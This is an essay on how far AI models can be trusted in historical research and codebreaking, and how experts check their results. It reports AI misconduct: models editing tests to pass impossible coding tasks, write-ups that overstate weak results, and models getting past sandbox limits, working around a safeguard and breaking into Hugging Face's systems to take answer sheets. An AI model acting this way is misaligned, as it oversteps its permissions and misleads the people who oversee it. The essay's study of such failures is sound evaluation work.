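A historian would probably want something like the last column, since a false attribution can stay in a library catalogue for decades. Search doesn't remove the problem because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

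Human preferences may add to the pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and how raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Because sounding sure is easier than being right, the model learns to sound sure.

A company can counteract these incentives, for example by penalising false claims in its own training even if the public tests don't. So the incentives give a reason to expect overreach, but only experiments can show how much there is.

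### What keeps a search going

Right-or-wrong grading also gives a model no reason to stop. If another hour of searching has a small chance of success and doesn't lower the score, the model's best policy is to keep searching.

A longer search turns up more false answers as well as more true ones. Suppose that in each hour a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a pamphlet's true author and a 2 percent chance of finding a convincing but wrong candidate, and that it stops at the first convincing candidate. Over a hundred such problems, spending up to ten hours on each would yield about 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, with 73 problems unanswered. Spending up to a hundred hours on each would yield about 32 right answers and 63 wrong ones, with 5 unanswered.

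Persistence has replaced most of the blanks with answers, most of them false. Any single answer is no less reliable, because two thirds of the answers are wrong in both cases. If the true author is not in the digitised records, every answer is false.

A prompt can also push a model toward claiming a solution. When Jaff told Fable 5.1 that a cipher should be easy compared with mathematics, a report of failure became harder to reconcile with the instructions. Similarly, telling a model that an unsigned letter "can definitely be attributed" rules out the answer that its author cannot be identified, which may be correct.

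But encouragement can also correct the opposite fault, giving up too soon. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of having Claude work on modern encryption. Claude was at first unwilling to attempt AES, the most widely used encryption standard. The researchers kept prompting it, and their last encouraging message repeated that they were not looking for "low hanging fruit". The project produced results on a reduced version of AES and on a newer system called Hawk, each at a cost of about $100,000. A model can therefore be wrong when it first treats a problem as hopeless, and a user who insists is not always asking for a false solution.

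### Coding tasks that no model can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures what models do when success is impossible. In an ordinary coding benchmark, a model writes a program from a description, and automatic tests check it. The researchers changed some of the tests to contradict the description. In a simple invented example, the description asks for a program that adds two numbers, but a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5.

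The test contradicts the description, so an honest model can follow the description and fail, or report the contradiction. A model can pass only by departing from the description, for example by adding a special rule for 2 + 2 or by editing the test. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and researchers can calculate it without judging the model's motives.

The leading models of the time cheated often, and the stronger ones generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of one set of tasks adapted from real software projects. Skill may explain part of the difference between models, since a weak model that tried to get around the tests might fail.

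Some behaviour called "cheating" has a fairly innocent explanation. A programmer who finds that a test and a description disagree may assume that the description contains a mistake. Codebreakers do something similar when they correct a garbled letter. The fault is in not reporting the change, because a user who sees only that the program passed will not know that the test and the description conflicted.

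The researchers also let models stop and flag a task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks then fell from more than half to about a tenth. This suggests that the model could often recognise the contradiction but had previously had no acceptable way to report it. Historians could easily do something similar by telling a model that "no solution" is an acceptable result.

*ImpossibleBench* dates from October 2025, so these rates may not hold for the newest models.

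### Questions that have no answer

Most historical problems don't contain a contradiction like the one in the coding tests. They lack the evidence that would settle them, so a test of whether models can decline to answer is closer to a historian's situation. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, put together 20 sets of questions and tried them on 20 leading models. Some questions have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or refer to outdated facts. (A false premise would be asking in which year Julius Streicher wrote *Der Giftpilz*.)

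Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were 24 percent worse on average, and they were worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

The result fits the argument about incentives. Reasoning training typically uses problems that have a correct final answer and rewards the model for reaching it. If every problem in training has a solution, the model never practises concluding that there isn't one. The same training helps a model work on a hard cipher for hours, so it may explain both the failure to abstain and some of the persistence Breen admires.

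*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had an internal representation of whether a problem was solvable, but often answered unsolvable problems anyway. Their errors were therefore not always due to a failure to detect that a problem was unsolvable. The paper also proposed a method that makes models abstain more often, which would be hard to do if the models lacked this information.

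Both studies date from the summer of 2025 and tested models that are now several generations old. Newer models can abstain at least sometimes. Claude left nine letters of Urquhart's poem unread, and GPT-6 Astra reported no hidden message in Dee's book. But these are single cases that people chose to publish, so they don't show how often newer models abstain. Repeating *AbstentionBench* on models from late 2026 would be far more informative than collecting more individual cases.

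### Write-ups that overstate weak results

A model can also do a task honestly, get a poor result, and then describe the result as better than it is. The research group Epoch AI found this in October 2026 with InnovationEval, a test of whether AI can invent new training methods. Epoch picked a recent method in which an AI model learns from its own past mistakes, then asked models that had never seen the method to find something that worked as well (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

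The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, but the models' write-ups overstated these results. Owen and Bye summarize the findings in their article's subtitle as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. Danziger's answer to his question about the baptistery is now online, which weakens that question as a test in the same way.

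AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Agents had made progress in many earlier tests, but on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had agents carry out whole projects, from the idea to the finished paper. It concludes that an automated reviewer's verdict on such papers can't be trusted on its own. Peer reviewers who considered the files behind each paper as well as the text identified three ways the work failed. The study also found that computing power was not the bottleneck, so letting the agents run longer would probably not have fixed their papers.

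The experiments on write-ups resemble historical research most closely. An attribution, unlike a cipher key, usually reaches readers as an argument in prose, as a machine-learning result does. Prose that makes 15 percent of a gain sound like a success could also make three shared phrases sound like proof of authorship. Epoch could expose the exaggeration by measuring the gain, but a historian has no such measure for an attribution.

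### Persistence that crosses a boundary

Persistence can also lead a model to exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes problems with an internal model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox (the closed environment in which they work), but this one often kept trying.

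In one case, the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions blocking it, whereas earlier models had given up on this step.

The model had found a real improvement, and several later record-holders in the contest credited it. So the model overreached in how it acted, even though its claim was correct. A historical equivalent might be a model that correctly identifies the artist of a sketchbook and then, against instructions, enters the name in a public catalogue because the catalogue invites corrections.

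In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved. It tried to get their private solutions, and when a safeguard blocked it, it worked around the safeguard. It told the user this in its comments, where anyone reading the log would have seen it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it after adding new safeguards. It also found that the models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped, which suggests that some of this behaviour came from forgetting. If the same is true of historical searches, a model will become less likely to follow a rule the user gave at the start, such as staying out of restricted scans, as the search goes on.

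The best-known incident, which Breen compared with the Enigma search, took place between 9 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI had set its models a test of hacking skill. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the models inferred that the company Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, broke into its systems and took the solutions. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the models, which carried on even though most of their attempts failed.

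Breen's comparison is fair about determination, but the conduct was very different because the agents at Hugging Face were trying to steal an answer sheet. No answer sheet existed for the Enigma message, since no codebreaker had yet broken it.

### The case for persistence

A model that gave up more easily would not necessarily be better, because it would miss some true solutions as well as avoid false ones. The OpenAI model that kept testing the limits of its sandbox had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Weierud reports that GPT-6 Astra tried many approaches to the Enigma message before it settled on the crib that worked.

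Church and Schneier hold roughly this view, as both think AI's main contribution to codebreaking is patience with extensive searching and testing. A commenter under Schneier's report on the Urquhart ciphers went further, saying the model had done more than apply computing power and praising its discipline in choosing a tractable target, using the structure of the book, and comparing the result with the historical context.

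Breen's *Using Opus 5.5 to discover a new eyewitness record of the dodo* (2026) describes an example from outside codebreaking. To find mentions of the dodo in the archives of the Dutch East India Company, he downloaded the transcribed records and ran a search that matches passages by meaning instead of exact wording. Claude Opus 5.5 then used dozens of copies of itself to read the matches, and ranked the best ones for him to review.

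Specialists already knew about most of what the model found among the millions of records, but one passage was apparently new to them. It comes from a journal probably written by the captain of the *Wapen van Amsterdam*, a ship that stopped at Mauritius in April 1615. The crew "caught many tortoises, dodos, and some geese and parrots". Breen found no mention of the passage in the specialist literature, and the timeline of dodo sightings had a gap between 1611 and 1616.

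The same search found a probable 1638 reference to the red rail, another extinct bird of Mauritius. The Dutch text uses the word *velthoenderen* ("field-hens"), which experts had already linked to the red rail. Historians had apparently overlooked this instance because a French scholar translated it as "partridges" in 1890.

Persistence did little harm here because each result was a short passage on a page that Breen could look up. He could reject a bad candidate in a few minutes, and even a hundred of them would have wasted only his time. He calls the finding publishable but not "earth-shattering", and asks readers who know early modern Dutch to correct the translation.

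Adding a good check to the earlier calculation greatly improves the results. Suppose again that each hour of searching has a 1 percent chance of finding the true author and a 2 percent chance of finding a convincing impostor, but that a check now rejects 99 percent of the impostors and the model resumes searching after each rejection. Spending a hundred hours on each of a hundred problems then yields about 63 right answers and one wrong one, compared with 32 right and 63 wrong without the check. The check makes the long search worthwhile because, without it, the model would usually accept an impostor before finding the true author.

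### From coding tasks to archives

The coding results can't simply be applied to history, partly because an agent given a coding task can often see the automated test it has to pass, so it can aim at the test and ignore the purpose of the task. In archival research, the nearest equivalent is a reader whom the model must convince, and no experiment so far seems to have counted how often models mislead historians to do so.

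Some behaviour that counts as cheating in a coding test is good practice in history. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, searched the records of AI agents working on 40 cybersecurity tasks for cases in which an agent had found the solution online. They identified three for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models they examined. A historian would want a model to find an existing solution. If Zettek and Patterson had put their identification of Chabot online, the best answer to Humphries would have been a link to it. The model would be overreaching only if it presented their result as its own discovery.

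Models' difficulty in stopping probably does carry over to historical research. They can fail to abstain even when there is no test to cheat, and Kirichenko and colleagues found this failure across many kinds of question. The tendency to oversell a weak result also requires only a report and a reader. How strong these tendencies are in the newest models, on historical material, remains a guess.

*Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on old encrypted postcards, most of them in simple substitution ciphers. It sensibly treats reading the symbols from the image and deciphering the transcribed text as separate tasks, since a model can fail at either. However, the study measures what the models can do. Testing their restraint would require including some postcards with no message, to see whether the models claim to find one.

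Nobody seems to have tested Breen's claim that models become determined once they judge a problem to be tractable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* comes closest, because it compares what a model registers about a problem's solvability with what it answers. But it does not measure whether a model that considers a problem tractable searches for longer or accepts weaker evidence.

An experiment with ciphers could test whether a model overreaches because it believes a task has a solution. A researcher would prepare forty messages of 100 letters, half of them enciphered German and half random letters, and ask the model to estimate its chance of solving each one before it starts. For a randomly chosen half of each group, the prompt would add that experts consider the message solvable. The researcher would record how long the model searches and how often it produces a reading of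 the random letters. If the added sentence lengthened the search and increased false readings, the model's belief in a solution would be a cause of overreach. If it lengthened the search but the model still reported no message in the random letters, Breen would be right about the determination, and it would be mostly harmless.

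## How experts check an AI's historical result

A historian who receives a finished solution from an AI has to judge it without knowing whether the message has an answer, unlike a researcher who has planted random letters among real messages. Codebreakers and historians developed many of the available checks before AI models existed, to deal with overconfident people.

### The Friedmans' criteria

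William and Elizebeth Friedman began their careers at a private laboratory whose owner believed that Francis Bacon had hidden ciphers in Shakespeare's works. They became two of America's leading codebreakers, and in 1957 they published *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*, which rejected this theory.

Shakespeare Authorship's *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* lists their criteria. The plaintext must be grammatical in the language the sender supposedly used, which rules out "Hearts green slow mud", and it must have a meaning, which rules out "Pain is a brown Sunday". It need not be true, because people can encipher lies. The key may be complicated, but it must be unambiguous, and anyone who knows the rules must be able to apply them "precisely and inflexibly". So two analysts working independently should reach the same answer, as the website David Hurley in Japan adds in its summary of the book.

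A loose rule for decoding a text can produce contradictory messages from the same lines. *What Counts as a Cipher?* (Colombo, 2026) recounts how Walter Begley rearranged the letters in the last two lines of *The Tempest*, "As you from crimes would pardon'd be, / Let your indulgence set me free", into "Tempest of Francis Bacon, Lord Verulam, do ye ne'er divulge me, ye words". The Friedmans used his method on the same lines to get "I wrote every line myself. Pursue no code", followed by a remark that Bacon was a fraud.

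The couplet's 55 letters can be arranged in about 5 × 10⁵⁵ different orders. Nearly all are gibberish, but a rough estimate from the redundancy of English suggests that thousands, and perhaps billions, would be readable. Begley could choose freely among these, and he didn't keep strictly to the couplet's letters, since his sentence needs three A's and the couplet has only two.

The Friedmans' demonstration works as a general test, in which a critic uses the claimant's method to produce a message the claimant would reject. William Friedman tested the economist Wallace Cunningham, who claimed to have found hidden stories in the plays, this way. According to TIME's *Education*, Friedman applied Cunningham's code and got a message that Theodore Roosevelt was the true author. A historian could test an AI's attribution similarly by asking for an equally good case for a different author. If the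 model easily produces one from the same evidence, the first case was weak.

These criteria expose arbitrary choices, but they can miss a false solution that follows a fixed rule. FOOT TWO KING AT TON follows such a rule, and only its meaning shows that it is false. Baber's replacements in the Zodiac cipher are also consistent. When the ciphertext is short, the solver also has to show that a sensible reading was unlikely to appear by chance.

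Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims* (2026), asks claimants to count every arbitrary path they could have taken. His example is a 16th-century book whose author used a pseudonym. The first letters of the lines in a 14-line poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET. If the book has five such poems, and a name could run down either the first or last letters, there are only ten places to look. But if a solver could take any of the first ten letters in each line, each poem would have 10¹⁴ possible readings, and finding a name would mean little.

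Shapiro also warns against calculating only the chance of the exact message the solver found. Shakespeare Authorship does this for an Italian romance of 1499, in which the large initials of the 38 chapters spell a Latin sentence meaning "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia". It multiplies the frequencies of the 38 letters and gets odds far beyond 10⁴⁰ to one. But any other sensible sentence would have impressed readers as well. At 3 bits of redundancy per letter, the odds against some readable sentence appearing by chance are about 2 × 10³⁴ to one. After this correction, chance is still a very implausible explanation for the acrostic, but it may be a plausible one for a name found in a 13-character cipher.

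### Verification and validation

Verification, in the narrow sense, means applying the proposed key to the ciphertext and getting the proposed plaintext. Validation means establishing that the sender used that key. The former NSA codebreakers who reviewed Baber's solution verified his steps, but this did not establish that the sender had used his key.

Láng's work on historical cryptology, *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* (2025), usually uses "confirmation" rather than "verification", because later evidence may overturn a solution that now looks sound. Láng allows "verification" for narrow questions that can be settled for good. He argues that how well a solution can be confirmed depends on the type of cipher.

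For a long message in a simple substitution cipher, verifying the key is nearly enough to validate the solution. Anyone can try the key on another part of the text, where a wrong key will produce nonsense. Weierud's check of the Enigma key was similarly convincing because most of the message lay outside the crib. Solutions to codes are harder to validate because each symbol may stand for a whole word. Láng imagines a solver who reads a text as a string of nouns with no grammar. Somebody else could assign different nouns to the same symbols and "prove" that the text is a list of demons or alchemical terms. A language model could write such a dictionary in minutes, and looking up the symbols in it would always give the claimed words.

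The Rohonc Codex, an illustrated manuscript in an unknown script, illustrates this difficulty. Gábor Tokai and Levente Király propose that its symbols represent words in an artificial language. In their reading, one combination can mean "we", "man" or "you", which gives them some room to adjust the text. Láng nevertheless considers the solution well confirmed, because vocabulary from one part of the book makes other parts readable. These include the Lord's Prayer and Gospel stories with the right numbers, such as five loaves, two fish and twelve baskets. Readers must learn much of the proposed language before they can judge the solution.

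### Replication with someone else's code

To replicate a result, a second person writes a new program from the description of the method and runs it on a separate transcription. Running the solver's own program again is quicker, but it repeats any mistake in the code. The new program and transcription can expose a bug, a dropped letter or an output that the model made up.

This worked quickly for the Zodiac killer's 340-character cipher in December 2020. Láng reports that many people tested the solution that Oranchak and his colleagues had found, got similar results, and had almost completely confirmed it by the night after the announcement.

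Even published arithmetic is worth checking. In his guide, Shapiro examines the pseudonym Alcofribas Nasier, an anagram of François Rabelais, and calculates the odds that such a match would arise by chance. Allowing for repeated letters, the sixteen letters have 16!/48 arrangements. This is about 4.4 × 10¹¹, but Shapiro gives it as about 4.4 × 10⁹. With ten plausible authors, the chance of a false match is therefore about one in 1.5 million, not his one in 150 million. His conclusion still holds, but an error of this size could overturn a weaker claim.

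Replication misses errors that both people start from, such as a faulty transcription or a wrong assumption about who the author was. The second person can also make a mistake, as the mistaken refutation of the Urquhart solution showed. When a replication fails, researchers should therefore compare the two programs step by step before discarding the result.

### Running the search where there is nothing to find

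In a negative control, experts run the same method on material known to hold no answer. The best-known example concerns the Bible Code, supposed predictions spelled out by evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew Bible. Its promoter, the journalist Michael Drosnin, said he would consider it a serious objection if someone found assassinations in *Moby Dick*. Láng describes how the mathematician Brendan McKay and his colleagues promptly found Indira Gandhi, Leon Trotsky, Abraham Lincoln and John F. Kennedy there, with the word "hammer" near Trotsky's name.

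Shapiro gives a subtler case. The literary scholar R. L. Winnick noticed that three lines of Shakespeare's sonnets contain every letter of WRIOTHESLEY at least twice, and took this as a hidden reference to the Earl of Southampton. As a control, Winnick then examined sonnets by other poets and found such lines about as often. He kept his theory, arguing that Shakespeare's three lines were especially significant. A control is useless if researchers can explain away the result afterwards, so they should decide beforehand what result would make them drop the claim.

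To test an AI solution to a number cipher, a researcher could shuffle the numbers to make twenty scrambled versions and give each to the model with the original prompt and time limit. If the model returned a convincing solution to even one of them, the method would be suspect. If it reported no solution for all twenty, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that falsely solved 14 percent of scrambled texts would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing every test. If the original search took six hours, the twenty tests would take another 120 hours.

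Scrambling also makes the test too easy in one respect, because random numbers lack the patterns people produce when they invent nonsense. A model might find no message in the numbers and still find one in Kelley's angelic book. A better control for that book would be gibberish written by volunteers.

Checking an attribution requires a different control. The historian could take a letter whose author they know from an offline family archive, remove the signature, and ask the model who wrote it. If nothing accessible to the model names the author, the model should say that the author can't be identified. Repeating the test with a handful of such letters would show how often the model names somebody anyway.

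### Evidence withheld until the answer is fixed

A solver who sees all the evidence can fit an answer to all of it, so the remedy is to withhold some. For example, a codebreaker gives the model the first half of a ciphertext, has it commit to a key, and then applies that key to the second half. In a simple substitution cipher, thirty withheld letters have about 96 bits of redundancy, so a wrong key has almost no chance of turning them into English.

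The solver should also commit to small decisions before reading the withheld second half. Láng points out that early modern scribes might or might not distinguish U from V, or I from J, and that they often repeated or dropped letters by accident. If the solver decides how to handle these cases while reading the second half, it becomes a weaker test of the solution.

This test fails if the model has already seen the withheld part, for instance if the whole ciphertext is online. It also doesn't work on a ciphertext too short to divide. For unsigned works, an unread document can serve as the withheld part, as Chabot's diary did when it confirmed the model's prediction about the sketchbook.

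### Copies and their history

A text may survive in several copies, called witnesses, that differ in small ways. Comparing them shows whether a strange reading comes from the author, a printer or a modern transcriber, and can also expose a fraud.

The Beale ciphers are three strings of numbers that supposedly describe a treasure buried in Virginia in the 1820s. James B. Ward was said to have solved the second in the 1880s by numbering the words of the Declaration of Independence and taking their first letters. When cryptologists repeated this, they did not get his clear message. Printed copies of the Declaration differ, for example in whether they print certain words as one word or two, and each difference shifts every later number. Beale had also miscounted in several places. Ward would have had to use the same version as Beale and make the same counting mistakes, yet he mentioned no difficulty.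 Láng asks whether this is because Ward wrote the cipher himself.

Comparing witnesses can't reveal an error that they all share, and the nine unread letters in Urquhart's longer poem may contain such an error.

Provenance research goes further back, tracing who made a document, who kept it and how it reached the archive. Finn and Khosrowi explain in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* why using a model makes this research more necessary. An archive's AI assistant can use only the documents that someone chose to digitise. The scan or transcription may also lose a change of ink or a second person's handwriting, which a historian would notice on paper. Readers can't see these gaps in a smoothly written answer.

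Checking provenance can expose a forgery or a wrong name on a folder. It can also show that two sources that seem to support each other both derive from a third. But a genuine document with a perfect record of ownership can still contain false statements. Finn and Khosrowi note that even dry administrative records may reflect what an institution wanted to preserve.

### A merchant's arithmetic

Some sources contain arithmetic that can be used to check a transcription. Humphries reports that GPT-6.2 Astra corrected his 8,002-row transcription of the Shipboy & Henry daybook, an 18th-century merchant's record, against images of its pages in only a few hours. The model multiplied quantities by prices, added up the subtotals and account totals, and looked again at the handwriting where the figures disagreed. Humphries had tried the task with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and neither did it as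 thoroughly.

In the old British currency, a shilling (s) was worth 12 pence (d). Suppose a row reads "1 lb of sugar at 1s 4d, 9s 4d". The total is 112 pence and the price is 16 pence per pound, so the quantity should be 7 lb. The transcriber probably misread a 7 as a 1, which is easy to do with old handwriting.

If the price is unclear as well, the row no longer has a single solution:

| Quantity | Price | Total |
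|---|---|---|
| 4 lb | 2s 4d | 9s 4d |
| 7 lb | 1s 4d | 9s 4d |
| 8 lb | 1s 2d | 9s 4d |

The model must then choose from the shapes on the page. In an earlier post, *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?*, Humphries describes reading old handwriting as this kind of logic puzzle, in which the reader uses familiar words to work out uncertain letters.

Once the model has used a total to repair a row, experts can't use that total to confirm the repair. They may be able to use a subtotal further down the page, because it depends on other rows too. Errors are therefore easier to catch in a ledger than in a single sum, although two errors can still cancel out.

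The arithmetic can't detect a misread customer name, or tea copied as tar. It also assumes that the merchant's original sums were correct. If his clerk wrote 9s 5d by mistake, a model that makes every sum balance will erase that mistake, which is part of the source. The safest procedure is to keep the clerk's figure in one column and the corrected figure in another. A historian could then draw a hundred changed rows at random and compare them with the images.

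### Literature searches and logs

Before calling a result new, a historian has to check whether someone found it earlier. The search should cover old catalogues, theses and foreign-language work as well as recent articles, and it should include variant names and translations. Breen's red rail would be easy to miss in a search for "rail", because the published translation said "partridges". The historian should also list what they searched, so others can see the gaps. Even a thorough search will miss unpublished work like that of the Fort William curators.

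To audit the log, an expert traces each claim in the write-up back to the page or program output that supports it. This can reveal an invented citation, a solution copied from a website, or a visit to a restricted archive. The auditor can also count the failed attempts, which readers need to know about to judge the successful one. The auditor should use time-stamped records rather than the model's own summary, which may leave out the same things as the write-up.

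Experts can't tell from a model's log alone whether its answer is true. A model can consult only reliable sources and still draw the wrong conclusion. It can also reach the right answer after a messy search. If GPT-6 Astra had tried a thousand foolish cribs before ROSENOW, the Enigma key would still work.

### Testing Aeneas with historians

Most reports of AI in historical research describe one success, but *Contextualizing Ancient Texts with Generative Neural Networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2025) compared historians, a model, and the two working together on Latin inscriptions. The paper introduced the model, Aeneas, which restores damaged inscriptions and estimates where and when they were carved. Aeneas learned from more than 176,000 inscriptions that historians had collected in digital databases, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

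Aeneas works from an inscription's text and a photograph, and can propose text for a gap even when nobody knows how many letters are missing. According to AIhub's *AI for the ancient world* (2025), it also finds parallels, meaning other inscriptions with similar wording or a similar purpose. An epigrapher (a specialist in inscriptions) can read the parallels and decide whether they support the suggestion.

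Nature Asia reports that 23 historians used the Aeneas model in realistic research tasks on inscriptions from the 7th century BC to the 8th century AD. They found its suggested parallels useful in 90 percent of cases, and their confidence in key tasks rose by 44 percent. Historians using Aeneas were better at restoring text and identifying the place of origin than historians or Aeneas alone. Its date estimates came within 13 years of the range specialists assigned. If specialists date a tombstone to between AD 100 and 120, for example, an estimate of AD 133 is 13 years out.

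The 44 percent rise in confidence is the least informative of these results, because a persuasive wrong suggestion would also raise a historian's confidence and leave them worse off. The comparison of accuracy matters more because it shows that the historians' work improved in two of the tasks. The researchers needed inscriptions with known answers to measure this, but a historian who uses Aeneas on an unknown text won't have an answer to check against.

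In an article for The Debrief, Whalen quotes a sceptic, Colavito, who accepts Aeneas as a starting point but notes that historians' praise for its "useful research starting points" does not make its results definitive or accurate. This seems right, and it fits the tool's design, since a historian loses little by following a suggested parallel that turns out to be unhelpful.

The study provides less evidence about persistence, because Aeneas gives suggestions for one inscription at a time and does not spend hours looking for a way to complete a task. The study also had only 23 participants, and Roman inscriptions are unusually formulaic. An epigrapher can often guess the second half of a standard dedication from the first, but this is seldom possible with a private letter.

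Later evaluations have not filled this gap. The postcard study by Antal, Pavuk and Zajac (2026) tested what GPT models could decipher, but did not compare historians with and without them. In *Reliability of AIs for historical research*, Durante graded six chatbots on history questions between October 2025 and early 2026. Their average scores ranged from 83 percent for explaining Chladni figures, the patterns that sand forms on a vibrating plate, to 44 percent for listing the five most important political events in Europe in the 1790s. These are one person's marks for older models, and the second question has no agreed answer.

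Durante says the chatbots "lured" her into lowering her standards, so that she began to give them credit for a promising lead when she had asked for a correct answer. A reviewer can guard against this by writing down the marking scheme before reading any answers.

### Experts' time

Láng writes that cipher scholars often receive solutions that are plainly false or too complex to verify. Disproving a bad solution can take considerable effort, and an AI can produce another almost immediately. If a model produces one solution an hour and a specialist needs a day to test each, the specialist will need eight days to test what the model produces in eight hours.

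Shapiro's proposal would shift some of this work to the claimant, who would have to supply the calculation of free choices. For AI results, a reviewer could also ask for a script that reproduces the answer, the results of any negative controls, and the number of failed attempts, and could delay checking the claim until the claimant provides them. But this helps only with claims that reach specialists. Finn and Khosrowi point out that members of the public who use an archive's chatbot may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, even if a notice on the page warns them to expect errors.

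### AI used to check AI

A second model could do much of the checking, and for some tasks this is fine. For example, a model can write a program that applies a cipher key, because anyone can compare the output with the claimed plaintext. Shapiro himself suggests using AI to build a tool to calculate unicity distances.

A second model's opinion on an attribution is less valuable. If 20 of a model's 100 attributions are wrong, a checker that misses one error in ten will miss two of them. But a checker that was trained on similar texts and searches the same websites may accept the same false arguments. If it misses six errors in ten, twelve wrong attributions will remain, now endorsed by both models.

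It helps to give the checker different evidence or a different task. A historian could ask one model to argue for the proposed author and another to search only for dates and places that rule him out, then look up whatever the second model finds.

### Checks that reject true results

Some genuine solutions look bad, so strict checks can reject them. Codebreakers often assume that no letter occurs three times in a row within a word, but Láng notes that careless scribes broke this rule. A reviewer who insisted on perfect spelling would reject correct readings of many real enciphered letters and of the Zodiac's 340-character cipher.

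Length requirements can also exclude true answers. Shapiro suggests that codebreakers might require 1.5 times the unicity distance, or about 38 letters for simple substitution, but many messages are shorter than that. He says a claim that fails such a test is "uncertain rather than necessarily false", especially when there is historical evidence for it. For instance, Rabelais's authorship of *Pantagruel* does not depend on the anagram.

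Colombo, who is sympathetic to the search for concealed structures in Shakespeare's title pages and dedications, objects more broadly that the Friedmans' standards suit military messages but exclude symbolic kinds of concealment that early modern writers practised. One precedent is a ninth-century poem by Rabanus Maurus, written in a grid. Large letters laid over the grid spell CRUX SALUS ("the cross, salvation"), and the small letters inside some of them spell the names of orders of angels.

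The example supports only part of the argument. The names of the angels in Rabanus's poem can be read in order, without rearrangement, so the poem meets the requirement for a rule without arbitrary choices. It would fail another requirement in Colombo's summary of the Friedmans, that the writer intended to send information secretly. Dropping that requirement would admit the poem but still exclude Begley's anagram.

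### Nothing like a proof checker

In mathematics, a program can now do most of the checking. Humphries mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which the program Lean can verify although human experts do not yet understand it. Lean checks that every step follows from stated axioms and earlier results, regardless of how long the model searched or how strange its route was.

Deciphering a long message with a proposed key comes close to this, but an attribution does not, because its starting points are claims about documents, any of which may be wrong. A program could confirm that the dates in Chabot's diary match the dated drawings in the sketchbook, but not that the diary is Chabot's, that the cataloguer read the name correctly, or that no companion drew the same fort. If the diary belonged to someone else, every later step could be valid and the sketchbook would still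 be attributed to the wrong artist.
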